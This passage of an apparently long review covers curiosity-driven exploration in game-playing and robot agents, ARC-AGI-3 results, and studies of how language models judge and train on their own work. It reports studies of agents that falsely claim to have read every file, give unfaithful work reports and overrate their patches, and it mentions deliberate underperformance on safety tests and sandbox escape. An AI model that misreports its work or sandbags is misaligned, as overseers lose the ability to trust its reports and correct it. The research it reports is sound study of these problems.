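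The best agent trained with random network distillation often found 22 of the level's 24 rooms but seldom finished the level. The last room is behind two locked doors, and the level has six doors but only four keys, each of which works once. The player must therefore leave two of the easier doors shut and give up the points for opening them. The agent's intrinsic reward for saving keys was too small to make up for those points, so it reached the last room only rarely, by accident. Burda and colleagues conclude that the bonus is enough for local exploration, such as deciding whether to touch an object, but not for plans that require many coordinated decisions.

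Even so, *Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (2024) still used the method six years later to get agents through *Montezuma's Revenge*.

### How much of the gain came from curiosity

When an agent with an exploration bonus scores well, the rest of its design may contribute as much as the bonus. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* therefore used the same strong learning algorithm, Rainbow, throughout and changed only the bonus. In that setting, the newer bonuses did not significantly improve performance on *Montezuma's Revenge* or on the wider set of seven hard games. On games where exploring is easy, some agents did worse with a bonus than with ε-greedy exploration, in which the agent takes a random action a small fraction of the time.

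The bonus from random network distillation still clearly helped the learner it was tested with, since the same algorithm scored 2,497 without it and 8,152 with it. Giving more weight to points further in the future also greatly improved the agent's score, and running 1,024 copies of the game at once gave an average of 10,070. The value of a bonus seems to depend on the learner that receives it, as the theory of optimal rewards predicts.

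### Going back to where the agent left off

*Go-Explore* (2019) outperformed the curious agents without using an intrinsic reward. The program keeps an archive of game states it has reached. It picks one, returns to it, acts at random from there, and adds any new states it finds to the archive. Once it has a good route through the game, a second phase trains a policy to follow that route, much as others had done with routes recorded by people.

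The method averaged 43,763 points on *Montezuma's Revenge*, while the best agents with intrinsic motivation at the time averaged about 11,500. With some easily supplied knowledge of the game, its average rose to 666,474, and its best run completed 1,441 levels. With such knowledge, it also averaged 59,494 on *Pitfall!*, where random network distillation had scored −3. Search alone does not explain this success. A classical planning method that looks ahead through possible moves scores zero on *Montezuma's Revenge* because there are too many moves to consider.

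The program still uses novelty to choose where to start exploring, favoring states it has visited less often, but no reward depends on novelty. In this respect it is similar to the robot that works through a list of untried buttons.

The 2019 program's weak point is that it returns to earlier states by restoring a saved game, and a physical environment such as a kitchen can't be restored that way. The follow-up, *First return, then explore* (2020), added a version that learns to get back to the chosen state without restoring a save. It also applied the approach to a simulated robot arm that had to pick up an object and put it away, with a reward only for success. *Go-Explore* is the most important of the older results on whether autonomy needs intrinsic motivation. It suggests that the failing agents lacked a way to keep track of promising places and return to them, and that a curiosity reward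 is one partial substitute for this.

*Agent57* (2020) returned to intrinsic reward and was the first agent to pass the human benchmark on all 57 games in the standard Atari set. It rewards itself for novelty, judged partly against a memory of what it has seen in the current game, but it does not restart from saved states. It trains a family of policies, ranging from very exploratory to focused on points, and learns during training which of them works best in each game. It scored about 44,200 on *Solaris*, where random network distillation had not helped, and about 2,600 on *Venture*.

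That design fits the evidence that curiosity bonuses help in some games and hurt in others, because the agent can learn how much weight to give curiosity in each game. But *Agent57* needed 90 billion frames of practice, equivalent to about 47 years of play, to reach its final scores. On *Asterix*, it scored about 2,800 points after the first billion frames and 763,000 at the end. A successor described in *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) scored 862,000 on the same game within 200 million frames, or about 39 days of play. On *Alien*, however, the successor had reached only a third of *Agent57*'s final score after a billion frames.

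### Playing without a score

All of these agents received points from the game. In their large-scale study, Burda and colleagues removed the points and trained agents on curiosity alone in 54 environments: 48 Atari games, *Super Mario Bros.*, two-player *Pong*, two simulated robots and two versions of a maze. They also removed the signal that a life had ended, because an agent can learn the task from it. In *Breakout*, for example, an agent rewarded only for staying alive will score well, since the game lasts only as long as the player keeps returning the ball.

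The researchers used the game's score only to see what the agents had learned. The agents outscored random play in 70% or 75% of the Atari games, depending on how they represented images. Random play is easy to beat, but in some games the curious agents approached the scores of agents trained on points. In *Super Mario Bros.*, an agent training on 2,048 copies of the game reached 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. Agents also avoided dying, even though they received no penalty for it, because death sent them back to the start of the game, which they already knew well.

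Curiosity can raise scores in *Breakout* because the pattern of bricks becomes more complicated and harder to predict the longer a player keeps hitting them. A curious agent therefore learns to keep the ball in play, and so scores points. Burda and colleagues suggest that novelty and score are roughly aligned in many games because designers make new things appear as the player improves. Curiosity doesn't help when the two aren't aligned. In *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*, the curious agent did worse than one acting at random. Very few workplaces or kitchens are arranged so that a newcomer who does the job well encounters new things.

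Competence that comes from curiosity may not last, either. In the other study, on random network distillation, agents trained without the game's score explored more than half the rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge*, and one found 21. Four out of five runs in the best setting peaked at 6,700 points, which is above the human average. Their scores then fell, because picking up keys and other objects stopped being rewarding once it was no longer new.

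The maze provides the clearest comparison between agents with and without curiosity. It had nine rooms, and the only task reward was at the far end from where the agent started. Agents trained on that reward alone never found the goal, while those that also had a curiosity bonus typically learned to reach it every time. Learning slowed drastically when the researchers added the noisy television, but some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently with enough training, so the bonus can remain useful despite such a distraction. The comparison did not include an agent with an archive like *Go-Explore*'s, so it does not show whether something other than curiosity would also have worked.

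Researchers are still working on the noisy-TV problem. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) returns to rewarding learning progress and compares this method with random network distillation and several other exploration bonuses in a 3D maze and in Atari games with added noise.

### When danger is interesting

The most suggestive sign of unsafe behaviour comes from Burda and colleagues, who noticed that an agent trained with random network distillation often began to play with dangerous objects once it had collected all the points it knew how to get. In *Montezuma's Revenge* it jumped back and forth over a moving skull, slipped between laser gates and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. They saw similar behaviour in *Pitfall!*.

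They offer the plausible explanation that such situations are hard to get into and survive, so they remain rare in the agent's experience, which earns them a larger bonus. In one recorded game, the bonus also jumped when the agent lost a life or narrowly escaped an enemy. The researchers let intrinsic reward continue past "game over", which may have added to this. It led agents to explore more rooms, but it also means that a curious agent loses less reward by dying. Nobody counted how often the agent took these risks or compared it with an agent that had no bonus, so this observation cannot give a rate of harm.

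When curious agents controlled both paddles in *Pong*, their rallies grew so long that the emulator began flashing random colours and stopped responding. The agents kept the ball in play because that was interesting to them, and they unintentionally hit a software limit that ordinary players would never reach.

### A robot on a play mat

A physical robot cannot practise in 128 copies at once, as a simulated agent can, and a year of falls would wear it out. Researchers working with real robots have therefore tended to use a small set of actions, and rewards that produce results quickly.

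The classic case is the Playground Experiment, which Oudeyer and colleagues reported in 2007 along with Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity. They put a Sony AIBO robot dog on a baby's play mat with toys. It could turn its head to look at the toys, bite them or hit them with a leg. It had no task, and its only reward was learning progress.

The researchers recorded which actions the robot chose over time and what its sensors registered as a result. The robot began with unfocused movement, then concentrated on particular kinds of action, often without facing anything it could affect. Later it bit the things it could bite and hit the things it could hit. Nobody had programmed that order, which somewhat resembles the way infants move from waving their limbs to handling objects.

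The experiment is good evidence that learning progress can organise a robot's practice. But the robot had no outside task that another method might have taught it faster, so the experiment is weak evidence on whether autonomy needs intrinsic motivation. The researchers had also chosen the robot's movements and sensors in advance, which made the space it had to explore much smaller. *MAGELLAN* now applies the same central idea to goals expressed in words.

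Simulated robots allow longer training. In their large-scale study, Burda and colleagues gave curiosity rewards to a four-legged "ant" with eight joints and to a paddle with two balls. The ant developed a movement that looked like walking, and the paddle learned to intercept and strike the balls. Such learning is hard to measure. The standard score for the ant is distance along a track, but the curiosity reward doesn't depend on following the track, so the researchers relied on video. Neither experiment can be used to study damage, since falling over doesn't harm a simulated robot.

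### Games without instructions

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit organisation that designs tests of general intelligence, released a set of games, described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), that come with no instructions on what the controls do or how to win. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The designers also left out conventions such as green for "go". The player has to experiment to work out the rules and the goal, and then reach that goal. Later levels combine lessons from earlier ones.

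Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept only those that at least two of them could finish on first sight. The often-quoted figure that humans solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people solved each game, not that a typical person solves them all.

To score each level, the foundation divides the human baseline number of actions by the player's number and squares the result. A model that takes 20 actions where the baseline is 10 gets 25%. Leaderboard runs end when a model has taken five times the median human number of actions. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels, finishing only the first at human speed is worth 6.7%.

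At release, the best frontier model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% under the scoring rules as revised in April. The best models from Google, OpenAI and xAI scored between 0.10% and 0.40%, so all of these models were well short of finishing even the introductory level of each game at human speed.

Rudakov, Shock and Cowley (2025), in *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks*, tested a simple method on an early version of the benchmark. Their program stored every state it reached as a point on a graph and systematically tried the actions it had not yet taken. It learned nothing and had no intrinsic reward, yet it solved a median of 30 of the 52 levels in the six preview games, far more than agents based on frontier language models. As with *Go-Explore*, keeping a record of visited states made exploration more effective. Such methods are at a greater disadvantage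 on the final benchmark, where squaring the score heavily penalises long searches.

The general models then improved quickly. In July, Claude Opus 5 raised the record from 7.8%, held by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, to 30.2%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September. That result is from the standard harness (the software that connects a model to the game), which lets the model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. With a second harness that also preserves the model's earlier reasoning between moves, Astra scored 99.9%.

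In one set of runs with that second harness, Astra used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. ARC Prize found that once a frontier model understands the mechanics, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person. It had expected AI systems to keep needing much more exploration than people, even when they solved a game.

Memory accounts for much of the difference between harnesses. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games when the harness discarded its reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest parts of the record. Keeping the reasoning and summarising the old record raised the score to 38.3%. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48%. OpenAI benefits from reporting a higher score, but the result makes sense. The forgetful bird in Sorg and colleagues'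 experiment also did better with a record of where it had looked than with the best reward found for it.

Giving models a better procedure also helps. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, had models write each game's rules as a program, check its predictions against what happened, and use it to plan. They report 99% with two Anthropic models and 95% with OpenAI's. ARC Prize has not verified these scores, which come from the public games. The team also reran low-scoring games with a stronger model or setting and kept the better result. Such tailored help calls for caution because, in ARC Prize's own tests, one hand-built harness raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on another.

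### What the general models imply about need

A curious agent like those of 2018 could not compete under these limits. The leaderboard allows 250 actions on a level that takes a person 50, and random network distillation took hundreds of millions of moves to learn *Montezuma's Revenge*. The general models start with a great deal of knowledge and reason about what to try. Their exploration looks more like that of the ideal Bayesian planner, which presses an unknown key because knowing what it does may help it win.

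So an agent can explore a new environment well without receiving a curiosity reward there. This seriously weakens the strong claim about learning, which would be hard to maintain now that a model uses fewer actions than most human players. The weaker claim still holds. A learner that starts from nothing and seldom receives a reward needs some help beyond that reward, and an intrinsic reward is one kind of help that works.

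The models may have had some training in curiosity, since the companies have not published everything that went into them. The Decoder points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of the games was public and could have rewarded the model for exploring and discovering rules in similar puzzles, though there is no evidence that Anthropic trained it on the test itself. On *Witness*, a private benchmark of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, than it did on *ARC-AGI-3*. It did worse than Opus 4.8 on a game that combined its rules in a less familiar way. A reward for exploring and discovering rules would be extrinsic, because people would have set the puzzles and the standard of success, but it could still leave the model with a lasting habit of exploring.

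The games provide much less evidence about whether an agent needs a drive to choose what to do. *ARC-AGI-3* lists goal-setting among the abilities it tests and says that the agent must pick its targets using "its own intrinsic drive" and cues in the environment. But the prompt for every model includes the sentence "Your goal is to win." The model therefore receives its final goal before the first move, though it still has the difficult task of discovering what winning consists of. In its September report, ARC Prize describes goal-setting more modestly, as identifying target states when rewards are sparse.

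ARC Prize notes that when Astra could write and run its own code in a sandbox, it showed no sign of trying to break out. This is mildly reassuring, but only about one set of puzzle games with fixed rules and a definite end. The benchmark does not record what an agent would choose to do after finishing every level.

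## Experiments on how accurately language models judge their own work

An agent that repairs software or researches a question often gets no clear signal that it has succeeded, whereas a game usually provides one. If the agent works alone, it has to judge when it has failed, when it has finished and when to ask for help.

### Calibration and self-correction

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of 100 answers that it gives at 80% confidence, 80 should be right. If only 60 are, it is overconfident by 20 points. To score a model that uses many levels of confidence, researchers sort its answers into bands and compute the expected calibration error:

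$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\big|$$

Here n<sub>b</sub> is the number of answers in band b, N is the total, acc<sub>b</sub> is the share of answers in band b that are right, and conf<sub>b</sub> is their average confidence. Suppose the overconfident model also gives 100 answers at 50% confidence and gets 50 of them right. Its error is 20 percentage points in one band and zero in the other, so its ECE is 0.10.

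Calibration alone doesn't show which answers to check. A model that succeeds at 35% of its tasks and always reports 35% confidence has an ECE of zero, but its confidence is the same for successes and failures. Researchers therefore also report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

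In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Saurav Kadavath and colleagues introduced a measure called P(IK), for "probability that I know", and found that models could predict which questions they would answer correctly. But in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang, Chen and colleagues found that models struggled to correct their reasoning without outside feedback, and that their answers sometimes got worse when they tried.

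A model can lower its score by reviewing its own answers. Suppose it gets 80 of 100 questions right at first. If it then corrects a quarter of its 20 wrong answers but changes a tenth of its 80 right answers to wrong ones, it gains 5 and loses 8, ending with 77. A model that starts with more right answers has more to lose in a careless review.

Much of the difficulty of self-correction seems to lie in finding the mistake. *AhaPro* (2026) cites evidence that models correct their reasoning better when someone points out where the error is. Longer reflection doesn't reliably help either. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) reports that in small language models, longer self-correction is associated with lower accuracy beyond some point, though this may be partly because harder questions prompt longer corrections.

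### Forecasting success on long tasks

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to forecast their success on 1,140 short programming tasks. Every model was overconfident, though most could tell easier tasks from harder ones better than chance.

The researchers then offered models nine contracts in a row, each paying $1 for success and costing $1 for failure. They chose the tasks so that a model could do about half of them. Accepting every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while accepting only the tasks it could do would earn a model about 50 cents per contract offered. The models saw the results of their earlier contracts. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the time, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and earned roughly nothing. The models' choices were close to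 rational given their own estimates of success, so their mistakes came mainly from inaccurate estimates.

In a third experiment, on longer software tasks, the models made a new forecast after each use of a tool. Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident as the work went on, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Barkan and colleagues had expected the forecasts to improve. Models trained to reason at length did no better than the others.

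In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) used 100 harder software tasks, which typically required changes to several files. One agent tried to solve each task. A second agent, built on the same model, estimated the chance of success. It could read the code but not run it.

| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
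| Forecast before the work began | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| Forecast three-quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| Forecast after reviewing the finished patch | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| The same, after instructions to look for bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |

Under Barkan and colleagues' contract terms, an agent with GPT-5.2-Codex's forecast of 73% success would expect to earn 46 cents per task but would actually lose 30 cents.

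Claude's confidence fell about as much on the tasks it went on to solve as on those it failed, so its cautious-looking 17% does not show that it could tell them apart. For all three models, the forecast made beforehand separated successes from failures slightly better than the review of the finished patch, although 100 tasks are too few to establish the difference. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch reassures the reviewer. In one case, the first forecast was 45%, because the agent might not know the exact name of a browser setting. The reviewer raised the estimate to 82% after seeing a tidy patch, but the patch failed.

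Telling the reviewer to look for bugs reduced overconfidence, but with GPT-5.2-Codex it lowered confidence in good and bad patches about equally. A statistical correction to the original forecasts was far better calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.01 against 0.30. For Gemini and Claude, confidence fell more on the bad patches, as it should in a useful review, but the sample was again too small to be sure.

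Training on real outcomes can improve forecasts. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, rewarded a small model for the confidence it stated at each step of text games and simulated online shopping. If c is the confidence and Y is 1 for eventual success and 0 for failure, the reward is

$$r = 1 - (c - Y)^2$$

A model gets the highest average reward when it reports its true chance of success. If that chance is 30%, reporting 30% gets an average reward of 0.79, while reporting 80% gets 0.54. In one game, training with this kind of reward cut the expected calibration error (the average gap between stated confidence and actual success rate) from 0.42 to below 0.12.

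The method depends on having a reliable Y. A model that had to supply its own Y could earn a high reward by grading itself generously. Hathidara also found that a predictor using only the step number and the length of the output matched or beat the trained confidence in two of three environments. The trained confidence still had an AUROC of 0.63 to 0.81 after the effects of step number and length were removed. The agent had mostly learned which tasks it would fail, and was less good at telling which attempts at the same task would succeed.

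### When judging is easier than producing

Self-checking rests on the hope that recognising a good answer is easier than producing one, which *OMNI-EPIC* also assumes when a model filters its own task proposals. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) gives this a precise form. Suppose a model produces n answers to a question, and a verifier f, which may be the same model, picks one. If y\* is the correct answer, the generation–verification gap is

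$$\text{gap} = P\big(f(y_1,\dots,y_n) = y^*\big) - P(y = y^*)$$

The gap is positive if the picked answer is right more often than a single answer would be. *Mind the Gap* (2024) points out that a model that always gives the same answer cannot improve this way, because it has nothing to choose from.

The simplest verifier is a majority vote. If a model answers yes-or-no questions correctly 60% of the time, the majority of three independent answers is right 64.8% of the time, but at 40% accuracy the majority is right only 35.2% of the time. Majority voting beat single answers on three test sets in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, but it favors consistent answers even when they are wrong.

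Web research may be a task where judging an answer is easier than finding one. In one question from *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), an agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. The agent needed several searches to find the name, Francis L. Bartels, but could then check each clue against a page about him. Across five models and three sets of questions, the agents' confidence at the final step had an average AUROC of 0.85.

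Confidence halfway through a run had an AUROC of no more than 0.60. Li and colleagues attribute this largely to changes of direction. On one set of questions, the agent changed direction at least once in 87% of runs, so its early confidence often concerned a line of search that it later dropped. They found that letting the agent finish, then restarting if its final confidence was low, was more effective than intervening midway.

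Judging a software patch without running it is not easier than writing it. In Kaddour and colleagues' standard review, the AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.58, where 0.5 is chance. The reviewer has to trace the patch's effects through code that may span many files, which is much of the work of writing it. A test suite removes most of that work if the tests cover what matters.

The two studies used different models and methods, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the task. The research agents could also look things up until the end, while the patch reviewers couldn't run anything. That difference still supports the same practical conclusion, that self-checking works better when the agent has something external to check against.

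### Claims to have finished

An agent asked to read forty files can tell from its own record, without making a forecast, whether it has opened them all. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents accurately report which files they have read. The researchers asked twelve models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6, to review sets of files small enough for the model to read in full. They counted a file as read if even one line unique to it reached the model.

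The agent left at least one file unread in 68% of 1,140 runs. Of those incomplete runs, it falsely claimed a complete review in 53%, failed to mention the gap in 27%, and disclosed it in the remaining 20%. Every model gave a misleading report in more than half of its incomplete runs.

Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of these defects, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. These rates come from five scenarios that the researchers designed to require thoroughness, and they warn against applying the rates to all work. They suspect that training rewards the appearance of success, but did not test this.

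Admissions of failure seem much more trustworthy than claims of success. In *AgentSWE* (2026), where agents built or improved other agents, all nine reports that conflicted with the record were claims of completion, and none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure conflicted with it. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) examined 339 claims that agents withdrew after a user challenged them, and found that 69% had overstated success. This is weaker evidence, because users have more reason to challenge claims of success than admissions of failure.

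### Favouring one's own answers

Developers often use one language model to judge the output of others, and sometimes its own output as well. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024), defined self-preference as favouring one's own outputs over texts by other models or people. They had models judge news summaries and linked self-preference to the ability to recognise one's own writing. But a model can meet their definition without recognising its own writing, since it may just favour the style in which it writes.

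A model may also prefer its own answers because they are better. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used tasks with checkable answers to separate justified preference from harmful preference, in which a judge picks its own answer even though it is worse. Much of the preference in capable models was justified, but when stronger models made mistakes, they showed more harmful preference than weaker models did.

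Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, noticed a further problem. A judge that got a question wrong may not know which answer is right, and may pick its own by chance. They therefore replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question, and counted as self-preference only how much more often the judge favoured its own. On one set of exam questions, Llama 3.3 70B favoured its own wrong answers 65% of the time and other models' wrong answers about 42%, leaving 23 points of bias. Across 37,448 comparisons, this control removed about 90% of the measured self-preference.

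Roytburg and colleagues also reran the news-summary test, with GPT-5 deciding which summaries were worse. GPT-4 showed the opposite bias in that test, picking its own worse summaries just under half the time but other models' worse summaries roughly 70% of the time.

Results for more recent judges are mixed. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) compared the average scores that ten models gave to their own and others' work. Kimi K2.6 scored its own work 1.09 points higher than others' work, while Grok 4.3 scored its own 0.67 points lower. The paper reports that apparent self-preference disappears when controls are applied.

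*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found the opposite with medical answers. All eight judges favoured their own model's answers, including two Qwen models whose answers the panel ranked last, and answer quality did not explain the preference. An unsure judge that ranked at random could move weak answers up towards the middle, but it would also move strong ones down, so random ranking cannot explain why the strong models favoured their own answers too.

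The size of self-preference therefore depends on the judge, the task and the controls, and it is probably smaller than it appeared in early tests. It also doesn't explain agents' overconfidence. In a small test by Kaddour and colleagues, GPT-5.2-Codex gave its own patches a 74% chance of success and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave its own patches 72% and GPT's 91%. All four estimates were too high, which suggests that general leniency is a bigger risk than self-preference for an agent that grades only its own work.

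### Which decisions an agent can make alone

An agent can reasonably decide whether to submit an answer or start again when the answer is easy to check against sources. People can also let it decide when to ask for help, and should usually believe it when it says it is stuck, but they shouldn't assume all is well just because it hasn't said so. An AUROC of 0.85 still allows confident mistakes, so irreversible actions need an outside check even when the agent is confident.

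Deciding which tasks to accept requires a track record kept by someone other than the agent. If the agent succeeded at only 35% of past tasks for which it forecast a 73% chance of success, its next 73% forecast should be treated as about 35%. This corrects the average forecast but doesn't identify which tasks the agent is likely to fail.

Tests can check whether code works, and a program can check whether the agent has read every file by comparing the list of files with the log. For work with no checkable answer, such as an essay, the agent needs another judge, preferably a model from a different developer, because *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites findings that models also favour others in their own family. If the dispute is about the standard itself, as with the household that dislikes how the robot lays the table, the judge has to be the person who wanted the work done.

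Accurate self-evaluation is evidently not necessary for doing difficult work. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 27 of Kaddour and colleagues' 100 tasks but could barely tell which ones it had solved. It could not, however, work safely without anyone checking. Whether self-improvement needs metacognition, as some researchers claim, is a separate question.

Better self-evaluation would also carry risks. Barkan and colleagues note that an agent carrying out a cyberattack would be more dangerous if it could predict which steps would fail and expose it. A model trying to deliberately score low on a safety test would likewise need to know which questions it could answer. If it overestimated itself, it would score lower than it intended, which might reveal what it was doing.

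## Experiments that train language models on their own judgement

Developers often improve a language model's mathematics by sampling several answers to each problem and rewarding those that match an answer key. For many questions, nobody can write a key. Since 2025, researchers have tried using the model's own assessment of its answers instead. This reward comes from inside the learner, as a robot's curiosity bonus does, but a curiosity bonus rewards the robot when its predictions fail, whereas most of these methods reward the model for being confident.

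### Rewarding confidence

Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) call the approach reinforcement learning from internal feedback (RLIF) in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*. Their method, Intuitor, repeats four steps.

1. The model writes seven answers to each of 128 mathematics problems.
2. The training program gives each answer a self-certainty score, which measures how far the model's next-word probabilities were from uniform as it wrote.
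3. The program compares each score with the average for the same problem.
4. An update makes the above-average answers more likely and the others less likely, with a small penalty for moving away from the original model.

The score is

$$\text{self-certainty}(o \mid q) = \frac{1}{|o|}\sum_{i=1}^{|o|} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(U \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid q, o_{<i})\big)$$

Here q is the question, o is the answer and |o| is its length in tokens (words or pieces of words). U gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability, and p is the model's set of probabilities for token i, given what it has written so far.

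Suppose the vocabulary had only four words. A model that gave each word a probability of 25% would score 0. One that gave 70% to one word and 10% to each of the others would score 0.43, and one that gave 97% to one word and 1% to each of the others would score 2.08. But a model that gave 49.5% to each of two words and 0.5% to each of the other two would still score 1.61. The score depends heavily on how little probability the model gives to unlikely words, and that probability can be very small even when the model is evenly split between the likely ones.

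The update favours answers whose confidence scores are above the average for that problem, whether or not they are correct. If three answers score 20, 22 and 27, the average is 23, so the update favours the third even if it is the only wrong one. The method relies on confident answers being right more often than less confident ones.

Zhao and colleagues tested training a language model on its own judgement, using Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model with 3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They trained copies of the model on the same 7,500 mathematics problems but with different rewards.

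| Reward during training | MATH500 (mathematics) | LiveCodeBench (writing programs) | CRUXEval-O (predicting a program's output) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 54.4% | 9.3% | 23.6% |
| Matching the answer key | 63.6% | 8.5% | 34.1% |
| Matching the model's most common answer | 63.6% | 8.6% | 29.9% |
| Self-certainty | 61.2% | 15.3% | 41.6% |

Training on self-certainty improved mathematics scores about three-quarters as much as training on the answer key. It did better than the answer key on both programming tests, although all the training problems were mathematical. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to rewarding the whole text instead of only the final answer. They also used Intuitor to train a model on programming problems, and the model began to reason in words before writing code.

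Part of the improvement comes from learning to answer properly rather than from better reasoning. A smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, initially responded to chat-style questions with repetitive nonsense and scored 0.2% on a set of school mathematics problems. After training with Intuitor, it scored 71.1%, so it must already have been able to do most of the mathematics.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, checked separately whether each answer was right and whether it was in the required format. Before training, Qwen2.5-3B got 291 of the MATH500 problems right, but 31 of those answers were in the wrong format. After 20 steps of training on its own confidence, it got 289 right, with only one of those in the wrong format. Its score therefore rose even though it solved no more problems.

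### Rewarding agreement

Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), which Zuo and colleagues introduced in 2025, rewards agreement among the model's answers instead of confidence. The model answers the same question many times, and the training program treats the most common final answer as correct. Answers that match it get a reward of 1, and the rest get 0. The update then works as in Intuitor. "Test-time" refers to training on the test questions themselves, without their correct answers.

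Suppose a model is asked what happens to a price that rises by 20% and then falls by 20%. The right answer is that it ends at 96% of the original. If the model answers 100% in six out of ten attempts and 96% in the other four, 100% wins the vote and all six wrong answers receive full reward.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, work out what follows. If p is the share of answers that agree with the majority, and a round of training runs until it can gain no more, the new share is

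$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + (1-p)}$$

In this formula β sets how strongly training penalises movement away from the model at the start of the round. If e<sup>1/β</sup> is 2, each round doubles the odds of the majority answer. Over three rounds, the share of wrong answers rises from 60% to 75%, 86% and 92%, while the share of right ones falls from 40% to 8%. The average reward equals the majority's share, so it rises from 0.60 to 0.92, and anyone who watched only the reward would think the model was learning. If the right answer had started with 60%, the same three rounds would have raised its share to 92%.

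He and colleagues prove that the majority answer's share approaches 100% if two assumptions hold. The first is that the most common answer never changes. This requires large samples, because with only five answers per round, "96%" would win the first vote by luck about 32% of the time. The second is that every update raises the majority's share. This alone doesn't guarantee the result, since the share could keep rising without ever passing 80%. The share does approach 100% in the idealised case, where every round multiplies the majority's odds by the same factor.

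They extend the argument to confidence rewards and conclude that all such methods "sharpen" the model's existing preferences. If a model's most common answer is right on 70 of 100 problems, training would move it towards getting those 70 right with a single answer. Before training, it could already have got them right by writing many answers to each problem and choosing the most common one.

To see whether real training behaves like this, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 problems, one at a time, with a confidence reward. On 22 of them, training only strengthened the answer the model already preferred, right or wrong. Two problems went from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

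Sharpening can still help with other problems. In another experiment, He and colleagues trained the model separately on six problems for which the highest-scoring answer was mostly wrong, and its answers to two unrelated problems went from wrong to right. They also trained it on 32 problems chosen because the majority answer was almost always wrong. After 100 steps the majority answer was wrong on all 32, yet scores on two competition tests had improved. They suggest that confidence may be a good guide on the new problems even when it is a bad one on the training problems. The findings on format suggest another possible reason, which is that a model can learn to finish its work and state its answer clearly even when it trains on problems it gets wrong.

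### Gains that reverse

Zhang and colleagues continued training for 80 steps. The table gives the share of MATH500 problems that three models solved when self-certainty was the only reward.

| Training steps | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-3B, already trained to follow instructions | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 52.4% | 63.6% | 53.2% |
| 20 | 58.3% | 62.1% | 63.0% |
| 40 | 52.6% | 59.1% | 64.6% |
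| 60 | 49.6% | 53.4% | 65.6% |
| 80 | 45.4% | 49.6% | 67.0% |

The ordinary model improved for about 20 steps but ended up worse than it began. The model that already followed instructions had no formatting problems to correct, and its performance declined from the start. The model specialised in mathematics was still improving at step 80, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to its much greater knowledge of the subject.

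They trace the decline to the model making less use of words such as "but", "wait" and "perhaps", where a line of reasoning can change direction. The model is usually unsure at those points, so rewarding certainty discourages such words. In Qwen3-1.7B, they fell from 5.4% of the text to 3.4% over the 80 steps.

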